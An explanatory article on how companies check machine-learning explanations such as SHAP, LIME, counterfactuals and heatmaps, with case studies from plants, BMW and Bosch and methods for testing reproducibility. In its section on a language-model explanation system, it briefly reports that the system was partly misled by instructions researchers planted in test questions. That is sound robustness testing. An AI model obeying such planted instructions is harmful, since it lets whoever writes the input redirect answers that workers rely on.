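# How People in Industry Check Machine-Learning Explanations Before Acting on Them

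## Models, explanations and the people who use them

Factories, banks and public bodies use machine-learning models to flag things that may need attention, such as a worn bearing, a faulty circuit board, a payment that looks like fraud, or a suspect entry in the data that the European Central Bank collects. These models learn their rules from past examples, and in many cases no engineer could follow those rules. Companies therefore attach an explanation to the output, meaning some information about what it depended on, so that the person who has to respond has more information than a score.

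An explanation is calculated with its own settings and assumptions, and two runs may give different results. The explanation may describe the model badly, or describe it well and still leave an inspector not knowing what to do. Somebody has to check explanations before anyone acts on them, and the people who build models share this work with the people who use them.

### A pump with a 30% risk of failure

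If a maintenance model gives a pump a 30% risk of failure, the operator can stop the pump, leave it running or ask an engineer to look at it, and each choice has drawbacks. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini quote a scientist at a manufacturer who had built a model to detect when oil pumps were running abnormally: "If you stop, then your manager would ask why did you stop it." The scientist thought that an operator with no reason to give could still fill in the paperwork, but might not be able to make the best case for the decision. Knowing which factor made the pump fail could also help prevent the next failure.

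The operator cannot tell from the percentage alone what period it covers, or whether "failure" means a leaking seal or a seized shaft. In *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) say explanations should help maintenance staff find the faulty component, judge the problem's severity and consequences, choose among repair plans, and understand the cause so that engineers can design it out. They also argue that the value of a maintenance system depends much less on the accuracy of its alerts than on what operators do in response. They do not measure this, but their wind turbine example makes it plausible. A turbine repair depends on spare parts, transport, available staff and weather calm enough to work on a tall tower, and the failure model has no information on any of these.

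Operators' questions are more concrete. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, describes a power-plant dashboard built around questions such as whether the anomaly has happened before, where it comes from, and what the signal should have looked like. A second dashboard, for a mining process, adds the question of how certain the prediction is. Only some of these questions are about how the model works. Operators can check the plant's logbook to see whether something has happened before, and certainty has to be estimated separately. An explanation of what the 30% depended on is therefore one part of what the operator needs, and it can take several forms.

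### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. For the pump, it might give 12 percentage points to vibration and 8 to temperature. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls this approach extremely popular. Two very common methods are SHAP, whose arithmetic follows, and LIME.

To explain a prediction, LIME makes many altered versions of the case, runs the model on each, and counts the versions closer to the original more heavily. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the results. The weights in that sum are the attributions. LIME generates the altered versions by random sampling, so two runs on the same case can give different attributions. One data scientist in a bank told Hong and colleagues that LIME was "highly volatile, depending on the seed" (the number that starts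 the random sampling). The same person got consistent results from SHAP, but said that this did not make them good enough.

For images, the explanation is usually a heatmap, which marks the areas that most affected the output. Circuit-board inspectors can use heatmaps, and so can vibration specialists, because software can turn a vibration signal into a picture of its frequencies over time. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) lists heatmaps of such pictures among the standard techniques. A bright patch over a connector shows where the evidence is, but not whether it is a bent pin or a reflection from the lamp. The circuit-board dashboard in the EXPLAIN Project guidebook pairs the heatmap with a picture of a compliant component, which the dashboard's users found very helpful.

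A counterfactual explanation instead gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For the pump, that could be the vibration level at which the risk would have dropped below the plant's alarm limit. *Explainable Anomaly Detection* (2024) treats counterfactuals as a way to answer "What if conditions were different?" once a model has flagged an anomaly. In the power-plant trial reported in the EXPLAIN guidebook, operators mostly rated counterfactuals very helpful because their existing control system did not show actual values against normal ones, and they had been making the comparison by hand.

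Some explanations cover the whole model instead of one output. A data scientist can produce one by fitting a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the complex model's outputs. The surrogate is typically a small decision tree or a list of rules, so an engineer can read all of it. But where its outputs differ from the complex model's, its rules don't explain what the complex model did.

The last option is to do without the complex model. A short decision tree, or a weighted sum with few terms, is simple enough to read directly. Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues (2026), in *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance*, took this approach with a rotary valve in a dairy pilot plant, which staff had been replacing every year regardless of its condition. They trained an Explainable Boosting Machine, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds them up,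 so a reader can inspect each curve. It classified all 258 test records correctly, while a linear support vector machine, a more conventional model, misclassified one. The Explainable Boosting Machine also needed less memory, energy and running time than the other supervised models.

Those figures should be interpreted with caution because the researchers created the labels with a rule. No accepted standard exists for a worn rotary valve, so they counted any record with an overall vibration magnitude of 0.5 or less as anomalous. The records also contained the three axis readings needed to compute that magnitude, so a competent model should recover the rule and the explanation should reveal it. The study is decent evidence that a readable model can run on a small computer beside the machine and show the rule it has learned, but it is no evidence that the model can recognise a worn valve.

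Hong and colleagues point out that even a model that is transparent in principle, such as a tree or a sum, becomes unreadable in practice when it has too many branches or terms.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the inputs are the players, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output.

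In words: start with no inputs, add them one at a time, and note how much the expected output changes when each one arrives. The size of the change can depend on which inputs arrived earlier, so repeat this for every possible order and take each input's average. In symbols, the SHAP value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

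where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, $|S|$ is the number of inputs in that group, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output for someone who has only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $i$.

Now the pump, with two readings. With neither reading the predicted risk is 10%. With vibration only it is 16%, with temperature only 12%, and with both 30%. Two inputs can arrive in two orders:

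| Order of arrival | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration, then temperature | 16 − 10 = 6 | 30 − 16 = 14 |
| Temperature, then vibration | 30 − 12 = 18 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 12 | 8 |

Vibration gets 12 points and temperature 8. Together they make up the 20-point rise from 10% to 30%.

Alone, vibration raises the risk by 6 points and temperature by 2, which accounts for 8 of the 20. The other 12 appear only when the model has both readings, and SHAP splits them evenly, bringing vibration to 12 and temperature to 8. An operator who sees "vibration 12, temperature 8" can't tell from those numbers that the combination matters most. Vibration's 12 points also don't predict what a repair would achieve, because a repair would replace a high vibration reading with a normal one, and none of the four risk figures describes that case. The formula divides up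 the model's prediction and contains nothing about bearings or seals, so it doesn't show whether vibration causes pumps to fail.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only this division meets three conditions. The starting value plus the contributions must equal the model's output. An absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall. When the model is a weighted sum and its inputs vary independently, the formula simplifies to the input's weight times the difference between its reading and its average, which an engineer could calculate by hand.

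The proof settles how to divide the 20 points once the four risk figures are known, but getting those figures is harder. Most models cannot run with a reading missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the results. Changing these cases, called the reference data, can therefore change the answer. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent. In a pump where a failing bearing causes both vibration and heat, the shortcut produces combinations, such as violent vibration in a cold casing, that may never have occurred at the plant. The number of groups also grows quickly, from four with two inputs to more than a million with twenty, so software usually estimates SHAP values by sampling or by using the structure of a particular type of model.

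### Two meanings of "explanation metric"

People in this field use "explanation metric" to mean two things, and confusing them can cause serious problems in a meeting. The term can mean either a number in the explanation, such as the 12 points for vibration, or a grade for the explanation itself, such as a score for how closely the attributions match the model's behaviour when someone alters the inputs. "Quality score" is a clearer name for the grade.

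The size of a SHAP value doesn't indicate its quality, because vibration could get 12 points from a sound calculation or a careless one. Exact SHAP values also add up to the rise in the prediction by construction, whatever four figures went in, so a correct total isn't evidence of quality either.

An accurate model can come with a misleading explanation, and a good explanation can reveal that a model is bad. The EXPLAIN Project guidebook recommends evaluating model performance and explanation accuracy separately, and notes that operators often do not distinguish the model from the explainer. This is understandable, since both appear on one screen.

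### Builders, breakers and consumers

Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, for 52 minutes on average, and sorted the people who work with a model into three roles. Builders design, train and test the model and connect it to the company's data. Breakers know enough about the subject to tell when the model misbehaves, though they may know little about machine learning. They include product managers, who check that the model serves the business goals, auditors, who check that it complies with the law, and domain experts such as process engineers. Consumers use the output to make decisions. In a plant, these are operators such as inspectors, control-room workers and engineers who expect a machine to fail. One person can hold several roles.

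People in different roles want different things from the same explanation. A builder may use it to find faults. One consultant said that the top-ranked inputs are usually banal and that the interesting ones start around fifth or sixth place, which suggests that agreement about the top of the list is a weak test. A bank's representatives wanted to know why the model had refused a loan, and preferably what would get it approved. When a builder and a breaker disagree about an explanation, either may be wrong. The same consultant said that clients have "superstitions", firm beliefs about what drives an outcome, and that most of these are true but some are folklore. Sometimes the fault is outside the model, in a data feed or a setting left over from the previous run.

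Most of this evidence comes from people who build models. Seventeen of the 22 participants called themselves data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and only one worked in manufacturing, so the account of operators' needs is largely secondhand. Researchers have since begun to interview users. *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0* (Mević and Krivić, 2026) reports interviews with four engineers at the chip maker Infineon, none of whom expressed a need for attribution scores. The engineers who keep production running wanted to know where to look for the error and whether the system had taken account of maintenance or a new product. Those who develop new processes wanted to know how confident the prediction was and what would happen if they changed a parameter. Four short interviews at one company are weak evidence, but they fit the complaint in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*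 (2026), a survey of research on factory work, that data scientists can interpret SHAP and LIME output but operators can rarely act on it.

Some designers produce separate explanations for two kinds of user. The system in *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025), developed with data from a Portuguese metro operator, shows the machine-learning expert the model's decision paths. The maintenance expert gets a sentence in plain language and a dashboard that plots the most relevant measurements in their normal and abnormal states.

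### Why checking is still unsettled

Explainability researchers have not agreed on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what an explanation is for and how to tell when it has failed. They used a language model to classify the claims of 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences. About 77% proposed a new method. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, or how well the explanation describes what the model does, but only 11% formally defined their goal and only 11% included a study with users. The classification is rough. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with the language model on 88% of them.

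They also surveyed people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Of the 34 whose answers they analysed, 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. To judge correctness, 44.1% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, 35.3% had used a quantitative metric (a quality score) and 11.8% (four people) had run a user study. More worryingly, 23.5% had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. These were the 14.7% who assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations and the 8.8% who were not sure whether they were correct.

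The 14.7% had used plausibility, the fit with what a person already believes, as a substitute for faithfulness. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge carries some of the same risk. If a model has learned something unsound, a faithful explanation will look wrong to an expert, who may accept an unfaithful one instead.

These numbers don't describe industry very well, because only six of the 34 respondents (17.6%) worked in industry, while 70.6% worked in academia. Respondents could choose several answers, so the percentages overlap. The figures exclude nine other people who had used only models readable by design. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who liked explanations may have been more likely to respond. Of the respondents, 44.1% reported that explanations had helped significantly and 32.4% moderately. This is consistent with the lack of checking, because a person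 can find an explanation useful without learning whether it was true. Moshkovitz and colleagues infer that practitioners neglect quality scores because nobody has shown that the scores matter for real work. That may well be right, but the published questionnaire had no question about the reason.

A reasonable objection to the paper's main argument is that quick, informal methods produce insights engineers can use today, and that deep learning advanced well ahead of its theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, since anyone could see predictive accuracy rise, and that explanation research has no such signal. Their answer is persuasive for industrial plants too. Engineers usually discover a wrong prediction when a pump breaks down unexpectedly or keeps running past a predicted failure, but they may never discover that a correct prediction came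 with a wrong explanation.

Without an agreed test, a company can still put its checks in a sensible order, based on what each one assumes. The first is reproducibility. If the software gives vibration as the reason on one run and temperature on the next, with nothing relevant changed, there is no settled explanation to examine. The second is faithfulness, which is whether the pump model's output really depends on vibration in the way the 12 points imply. The third is whether a process engineer finds that dependence consistent with how pumps fail. This check comes after faithfulness because otherwise nobody can tell whether an odd answer reflects the model or the explainer. The last is usefulness to the person deciding, which an explanation can lack even if it passes the other checks. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a counterfactual may match the model exactly and still be worthless if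 it calls for a change that nobody can make. For the pump, that might be cooler weather. The first two checks need little more than the model, its data and a computer. The other two take up the time of engineers and operators, and sometimes of the plant, which is another reason to leave them until the explanation has passed the first two.

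## Choosing an explanation for the person who must act

Someone has to choose what kind of explanation to produce before anyone can check it. This step is easy to skip because standard software can draw a SHAP chart for almost any model. It is better to start by writing down the decision the explanation will support, who makes it, how much time they have, and what they are able to do.

### Start with the decision

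For the pump, the description might be that the night-shift operator has ten minutes to decide whether to leave the pump running, slow it down, stop it or call the engineer. An explanation is worth showing to this operator if it could change that decision. An attribution that puts nearly all the risk on one temperature reading could change it, because the operator can look at the gauge on the casing and see whether the sensor has failed. The data scientist who maintains the model may want a chart of the inputs that mattered most over the past year, but that chart could not change the operator's decision. A planner who has until Friday to book a repair crew probably needs different information.

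Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, interviewed five operators in the control room of a paper mill. The operators have little time to read explanations and wanted brief, direct communication. One suggested that the system should propose something to do. An adjustment to the pulping process typically takes hours to show its effect, so the operators can't easily test an explanation by acting on it.

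The EXPLAIN Project guidebook recommends learning all this at the workplace before building anything, then writing down what operators need as questions they might ask about the model. Its interview list starts with the process, its risks and the operators' goals, moves on to the systems they already use ("Are the systems always correct?"), and covers explanations near the end. That order is sensible because most operators can describe a difficult night shift in the control room much better than they can say which explanation method they would like.

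### What each form lets a person check

Designers can show an operator attributions, heatmaps, counterfactuals, a similar past case or a few sentences of text. Each form helps the operator make some checks but can also lead to mistakes.

| Form | What a person can check with it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Whether the model relied on relevant readings from working sensors | Readers take a high number for the cause of the fault, or for the thing to adjust |
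| Heatmap | Whether the model responded to the part or to the background | A bright area looks like a diagnosis but only gives a location |
| Similar past case | What happened last time and what solved it | Two cases can match on every recorded reading and differ in something nobody recorded |
| Counterfactual | How far a reading is from the value that would change the output | The change may be impossible, or may lower the predicted risk without repairing the machine |
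| Written text | The main reasons, without learning to read a chart | Smooth wording can hide sizes and uncertainty, or add claims that nobody calculated |

Past cases are useful largely because of what people wrote about them. In the power-plant trial described in the EXPLAIN guidebook, operators found past cases very helpful, especially when the dashboard linked them to logbook entries that could suggest a solution. The project's dashboard for a copper plant drew the earlier trend on top of the current one, which could confuse people. Software can also pick past cases by comparing sensor readings without using the model. Those cases tell the operator about the plant but don't explain why the model raised the alarm.

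A written explanation can report an attribution, a counterfactual or a past case, so a company has to choose the content as well as the presentation. A study at the car manufacturer BMW shows how one team made both choices.

### Why goodwill assessors preferred text

When a car breaks down after its warranty has run out, the manufacturer may still pay part or all of the repair bill to keep the customer loyal. Dealers submit requests for these goodwill payments, and a BMW assessor decides what percentage of the bill to cover, from 0% to 100%. In an earlier set of 688,879 requests, fixed rules settled 51% and people assessed the rest. BMW had trained a model on past decisions to recommend a percentage, but the people responsible for the process were reluctant to rely on a model they could not inspect.

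*Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-phase process for choosing an explanation and applies it to this model. The team identifies the people involved, chooses an explanation method, chooses how to present the explanation, builds it, tests it technically, and asks the same people what they think of it. The team can then repeat the process. BMW funded the study and employed two of its five authors.

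The study proposed that the assessor and the model each arrive at a percentage independently. If the two differed, the assessor would read the explanation and decide whether to revise their own figure.

To choose a method, Haas and colleagues surveyed 36 people who worked on goodwill in one market: 16 assessors, eight domain specialists who check that the model behaves properly, and 12 technical staff. Respondents rated the usefulness of attributions, rules, similar cases and counterfactuals on a five-point scale. The specialists and technical staff gave attributions for single decisions a median of "strongly agree". Every other median was "agree", including all of the assessors', so the survey did little to separate the methods for the people who would use them. The researchers suspect that many respondents did not fully understand how the methods differed. They had expected rules to win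 because BMW already used a rule-based system, and they think that system's age and complexity put people off.

They went ahead with SHAP and prepared four designs. Two were charts that showed how much each input raised or lowered the recommendation relative to the average. The other two were text. One listed the strongest reasons for a higher and a lower payment, and the other also compared the model's recommendation with the amount the dealer had requested.

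In a second survey, 23 people (11 assessors, six specialists and six technical staff) picked their favourite of four designs, and the text that mentioned the dealer's request came first. The confidence interval for its share of the choices was 31% to 69% among all respondents and 39% to 90% among assessors. These ranges are wide, but both are above the 25% or so expected if all four designs were equally popular, so the preference is fairly convincing. It also makes sense, because an assessor who disagrees with the model needs the arguments on each side and may have to repeat them to a dealer.

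However, the text gives the reasons in order but not their sizes, so an assessor can't tell whether the first outweighs the second by a little or a lot. The lower part of the order is also unreliable. Haas and colleagues took 100 test cases and made changes that should hardly matter, such as moving the car's age by up to a month or the parts cost by up to 10. The top two inputs changed in 4% of the explanations for labour costs and in none of those for parts. The top five changed in 47% of the explanations for labour costs and 53% of those for parts. The model has 26 inputs and the text keeps roughly the strongest 15% at each end, so it can list about four reasons for and four against. Assessors should probably ignore the order of the last few.

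The researchers also tested whether the attributions described the model. In 578 test cases, they replaced the inputs' values with random ones, starting with the most important input. The prediction error jumped after the first replacement and kept rising before levelling off. This supports the attributions, but replacing inputs in a random order would also raise the error, and the paper does not report that comparison. Each explanation took about 25 seconds to calculate, which would be slow for an operator facing an alarm but was acceptable here because the software can finish before an assessor opens the request.

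At the end of the second survey, the median respondent agreed that the explanation had increased their trust, that they would follow the recommendation because of it, and that it would help them finish faster. These answers don't show that assessors made better decisions. Someone who trusts the system more may also follow more of its bad recommendations. The quality of a goodwill decision is hard to judge because nobody can see how the customer would have reacted to a different payment. A controlled trial could still compare what assessors do with and without the explanation, but the study did not include one. Haas and colleagues warn of over-reliance and suggest monitoring for signs that assessors are accepting or rejecting the model's advice wholesale.

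### When operators read "important" as "cause"

Attributions did worse in two control rooms. In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, part of the EXPLAIN project, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) tested a dashboard with eight operators at a copper plant and six at a pulp mill. At the copper plant, the model forecast the copper concentration in flotation, which uses bubbles to separate minerals from ground ore. At the mill, it forecast Kappa, a measure of how much lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres, remains in the pulp. The main explanation was a grid of scores showing how much each sensor had affected the forecast.

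The researchers asked operators to predict the model's output, compare the explanations and rate their satisfaction. They then interviewed the operators, and the published findings come from those interviews. For safety, the sessions took place on a separate system in a separate room, so nobody used the dashboard while running the plant.

The grid did help by leading operators to look at the high-scoring sensors first. But most did not understand it at first glance, and those who knew less about AI commonly took the important sensors to be causes. They were baffled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa, since Kappa does not cause itself. A data scientist would expect that result because the current value is often a good guide to the next one. At the copper plant, the grid also included inputs that exist only in the model and that operators never work with, such as a coded day of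 the month. Even after browsing a sensor's readings, operators struggled to see why it had received its score. Most also thought the model adjusted the important inputs by itself to improve the result, perhaps because other automatic controls in their plants do that.

The layout added to the difficulty because operators normally plot several sensors together and look for patterns, but the prototype made them find one sensor, remember its value and scroll to the next. Another panel showed how accurate past forecasts had been, but some operators read its ranges as limits they should keep the process within.

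Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone is not enough for these users. They have good evidence of the misreadings, and several appeared at both plants. Their evidence for what would work better is weaker, because each participant saw all the explanations at once.

In the EXPLAIN project's power-plant trial, by contrast, operators rated feature importance the most helpful explanation, probably because they had a different task. A power-plant operator who sees an anomaly has to send someone to find it, and the highest-scoring sensor is a reasonable place to start looking. A pulp operator has to decide what to change, which requires knowing what causes what, and feature importance doesn't provide that information.

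*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* describes the same gap in a system that estimates factory workers' fatigue. SHAP identified chest-sensor movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors, but the dashboard could not turn these into actions a supervisor could take. The survey calls for instructions such as "lower the bench 85 cm to reduce overhead reaching", which designers would write for a particular role and test with people in that role.

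The aim is right, but no attribution contains such an instruction. It has to come from someone who knows that the height of the bench makes people reach and that reaching tires them. A wrong instruction may do more harm than a vague chart, because people may simply carry it out. Even the survey's example needs correcting, since lowering a bench by 85 cm would leave most benches close to the floor.

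Operators tend to treat the model and the explainer as one thing, which makes misreadings harder to correct. After a wrong forecast, an operator may stop believing a sound explanation, and an odd explanation may make an operator distrust a good model. Some operators told Zhang and colleagues that they would trust the model less if its forecasts did not match what happened later. That is reasonable, but comparing forecasts with outcomes doesn't show whether they should trust the explanation grid.

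Zhang and colleagues also suggest that showing the variables operators consider essential can build trust, even when the model relies on others. This is risky if the dashboard presents those variables as the explanation, because it would hide the difference between the two sets, which a process engineer needs to see. A safer dashboard would show the readings operators usually check and the readings the forecast depended on in separate, clearly labeled panels.

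### Choosing by questionnaire score

Interviews and site visits take time, so a company may prefer to rank candidate explanations by a score. Reis, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) devised such a score in *A context-aware decision support system for selecting explainable artificial intelligence methods* and tried it at Bosch's automotive electronics business in Portugal, on a model that estimates demand for components. A senior expert there required only that the explanations be visual, so the researchers prepared eight kinds of chart.

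Raters fill in a questionnaire about their trust in the model before and after they see a chart, and another about their satisfaction with the chart. The formula combines the answers into a "degree of trust-satisfaction", or DoTS, for each method $g$:

$$\text{DoTS}_g=\frac{\sum_r w_r\,\bigl[a\,T_{g,r}+(1-a)\,S_{g,r}\bigr]}{\sum_r w_r}$$

Here $T_{g,r}$ is the change in rater $r$'s trust, on a scale where 0 is the largest possible fall, 0.5 is no change and 1 is the largest possible rise. $S_{g,r}$ is satisfaction from 0 to 1, $a$ is the share of the score that depends on trust, and $w_r$ is a weight for the rater's experience. (In the paper, $a$ can differ between raters.) DoTS is a quality score based on how people feel about an explanation, and it does not test whether the explanation is true.

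The weights can change the score considerably. Reis and colleagues give an example in which two people rate a method as perfect and a third rates it as useless. If the third person is the experienced one and has a weight of 1, while the others have 0.25 each, the score is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.33. If the two satisfied people have weights of 1 each and the critic has 0.25, the score is 2 ÷ 2.25, or about 0.89.

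In the Bosch trial, the researchers set the experience weights themselves, from 0.25 for people with less than three years' experience to 1 for those with more than ten. They tried values of $a$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025. Five technical experts from Bosch and five academic researchers rated the charts. The waterfall plot, which shows SHAP values as steps from the average prediction to the current one, ranked first for the Bosch group at every value of $a$. The academics preferred the decision plot, another SHAP chart.

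The Bosch result is less reliable than it looks, because the group disagreed more about the waterfall plot than about most of the other charts. Reis and colleagues attribute the plot's high score to a single rater with more experience. That rater had four to six years' experience and the other four had up to three, so the researchers' scale gave that one person a third of the total weight. Where agreement matters more, Reis and colleagues would choose a chart of accumulated local effects, which scored only slightly lower and shows how the model's predictions tend to change as one input changes.

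Trust barely rose with any of the charts, although people were fairly satisfied with them. The trust scores may contain an error. One of the seven statements was "I am wary of the ML model", and the published formula does not reverse the answer to it. Unless the researchers reversed it beforehand, greater wariness raised the trust score.

The Bosch raters were mainly data scientists aged 30 or younger, so their preferences may be a poor guide to what a purchasing planner needs. The researchers explained a random forest, although a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar past records, was slightly more accurate. They considered the nearest-neighbour method explainable by nature and wanted a black box to test explanations on. That is reasonable in research, but a company with the same results should normally use the simpler model.

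### Text from a language model

Haas and colleagues' software filled in a fixed layout, whereas a language model can write a new answer to each question, including follow-up questions nobody planned for. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a robot that places screws into holes at different angles. Machine-learning models predict whether each placement will succeed. The researchers stored facts about the tasks, data, models and explanations in a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. The language model picks a starting point in the graph, requests linked items until it has enough information, and writes the answer.

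Twenty people with professional experience in AI rated eight answers written for developers and eight written for workers, using a scale from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, understandability, structure and length. Most ratings were in the middle to upper part of the scale. The developer answers scored slightly higher, and their ratings varied less. For the worker answers, ratings for length fell as the questions became more complex. Some participants found unexplained technical terms confusing, and participants wanted a short summary before the detail.

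"Developer" and "worker" were roles, and the same 20 people rated both. No factory workers took part, so the worker ratings show what AI professionals think would suit a worker. The researchers had checked the facts in every answer beforehand so that people would judge only the presentation. The ratings therefore don't show how often the system gets its facts wrong in daily use, or whether the text matches what the prediction model did. No one had to make a decision with the answers, so a clear explanation could still have led a worker to the wrong action.

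The researchers also tested the system on a separate set of 24 difficult questions. When asked "What task is easier?", it answered that picking up screws was easier than placing them, partly because the database linked no models to the picking task. A missing record is poor evidence that a task is easy, and the system should have asked what "easier" meant. Yet the answer was tidy, compared the two tasks point by point and would probably have scored well for clarity. The system also gave guidance for actions it could not perform and was partly misled by some instructions that the researchers planted in questions. It did better on questions that linked several tasks, models and datasets, provided the database held the necessary records. The researchers used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a newer model may avoid some of these errors, but a company would have to try its own difficult questions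 on the new system to find out.

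## Checking that the explanation can be reproduced

Before a process engineer spends an afternoon investigating an explanation such as "vibration 12, temperature 8", somebody should calculate those numbers again. The model builder can usually do this with a few lines of code. Different numbers don't always mean that something is wrong, because some changes alter the question being asked and should therefore give a different answer. To distinguish these changes from errors, the builder first repeats the calculation with nothing changed, then changes one thing at a time.

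| What changes | What a difference usually means | Is the difference legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An unrecorded setting, software update or data correction | No, apart from rounding |
| The explainer's random seed | The software took too few samples | Only if the conclusion stays the same |
| The reference data | The explanation makes a different comparison | Yes, if someone chose the comparison on purpose |
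| The model, retrained the same way | The data leave open which inputs a good model uses | Yes, since each explanation may be right about its own model |
| The model, replaced by an equally accurate one | There are several ways to predict the same failures | Yes, but it weakens any claim about the pumps themselves |
| The explanation method | The methods measure different things | Often |

### Run it again unchanged

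The builder should first confirm that the model still gives 30% for this pump. If that figure has changed, the model or its inputs have changed, and the attributions must have changed too. If the figure is the same but the attributions differ by more than rounding, something that affects them was not recorded. A colleague may have updated the software, or the explainer may be making random choices that differ between runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, warn that when a common version of SHAP samples groups of inputs, its seed setting does not control all of the randomness.

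A useful record includes the trained model, the readings exactly as the model received them, the reference data, the software versions and every seed. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) recommend recording the hardware, the software and a separate seed for each random part of training, because a single general seed may not be enough to rebuild the same model.

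### Decide what counts as the same answer

It's best to decide which parts of the explanation must stay the same before anyone has seen the reruns and come to prefer a result. An operator who will check only the first gauge on the list needs the first input to stay the same, but an engineer planning a week of tests may care about the top five.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, turned data scientists' ideas of disagreement into a set of measures, and three of them cover most needs. Rank correlation compares the order of the inputs in two lists. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

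$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $d_i$ is how many places input $i$ has moved. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Top-k overlap is the share of the first $k$ inputs that appear in both lists, in any order. Sign agreement is stricter, counting an input only if it is in both top-k lists and pushes the output in the same direction in each.

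Suppose five causes ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 come out as 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a second run. Four causes have moved one place each, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × 24), or 0.8. The top three are the same set, so their overlap is complete. But the first cause has changed, so an operator who checks only that one would go to a different part of the pump. Neither measure would change if a cause went from +6 points to −6, because software usually ranks attributions by size and ignores the sign.

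Rank correlation overstates agreement between long lists. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies would travel by air or by surface, using 47 inputs. The correlation between any two models' average rankings was between 0.83 and 0.98, largely because most of the inputs hardly mattered in any of the six models. The overlap between two models' top five inputs averaged only 0.44. The paper used a stricter version of top-k overlap, which divides the number of shared inputs by the number of distinct inputs across both lists, so two top-five lists with three inputs in common score 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. The two models with the least overlap shared only one of their top five inputs.

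### Why a new seed changes the numbers

LIME's weights vary between runs because it samples at random. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that SHAP always gives the same explanation for the same logistic regression model, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. For most complex models, however, SHAP's explanations can also vary because the software relies on sampling. It tries only some of the possible groups of inputs, and it fills in the inputs left out of each group with values from a limited number of reference cases.

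Drawing different reference cases can change which input SHAP ranks first. Hwang and colleagues kept the model and the case fixed and ran SHAP five times, drawing 100 new reference cases from the same training data each time. With a neural network on two small datasets, the input that most often ranked first did so in about 96–97% of runs. On a larger credit dataset, the figure was only 70%, and 42.9% of pairs of runs disagreed about the top input. That dataset had ten inputs, few enough for the software to try every combination of them, so the choice of reference cases probably explains most of the disagreement.

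How much two sets of attributions appeared to differ depended on the measure. When Hwang and colleagues measured the numerical distance between them, about 0% of comparisons passed their threshold for a notable difference. When they compared the top three inputs on the credit dataset, 49% did. The attributions were often small and close together, so tiny changes could reorder them. Explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident.

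The remedy is to repeat the calculation and report the spread. Suppose the real pump model has forty inputs, and in 25 runs with different seeds, vibration's contribution averages 12 points with a standard deviation of 2. If the results follow a bell curve, about 95% of single runs will fall between 8 and 16, so a dashboard that shows one run should give that range. The average of the 25 runs varies much less, with a standard error of 2 ÷ √25, or 0.4, so a dashboard that shows the average can give a range of roughly 11.2 to 12.8.

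The builder should subtract temperature's score from vibration's within each run to check whether vibration ranks first, because the two scores may rise and fall together. If the difference averages 4 points with a standard deviation of 3, temperature will still rank higher in about one run in eleven. Most operators would probably find "vibration came first in 23 of 25 runs" easier to use than either interval.

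Repeating the calculation can take a long time. One of Hwang and colleagues' calculations, covering 9,000 cases, took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor, so five runs took about five days. A plant could repeat the calculation only for alarms where the top two inputs are close in importance. More runs cannot correct a poor choice of reference data, because every run would use the same data.

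### Choose the reference data to fit the question

Suppose the risk figures in the original pump example came from comparing the pump with every pump in the plant. The builder now compares it only with others of its type, which tend to vibrate more. The same model still gives a risk of 30% with both readings known, but the risk rises from 10% to 14% with neither known, from 16% to 18% with only vibration known, and from 12% to 24% with only temperature known.

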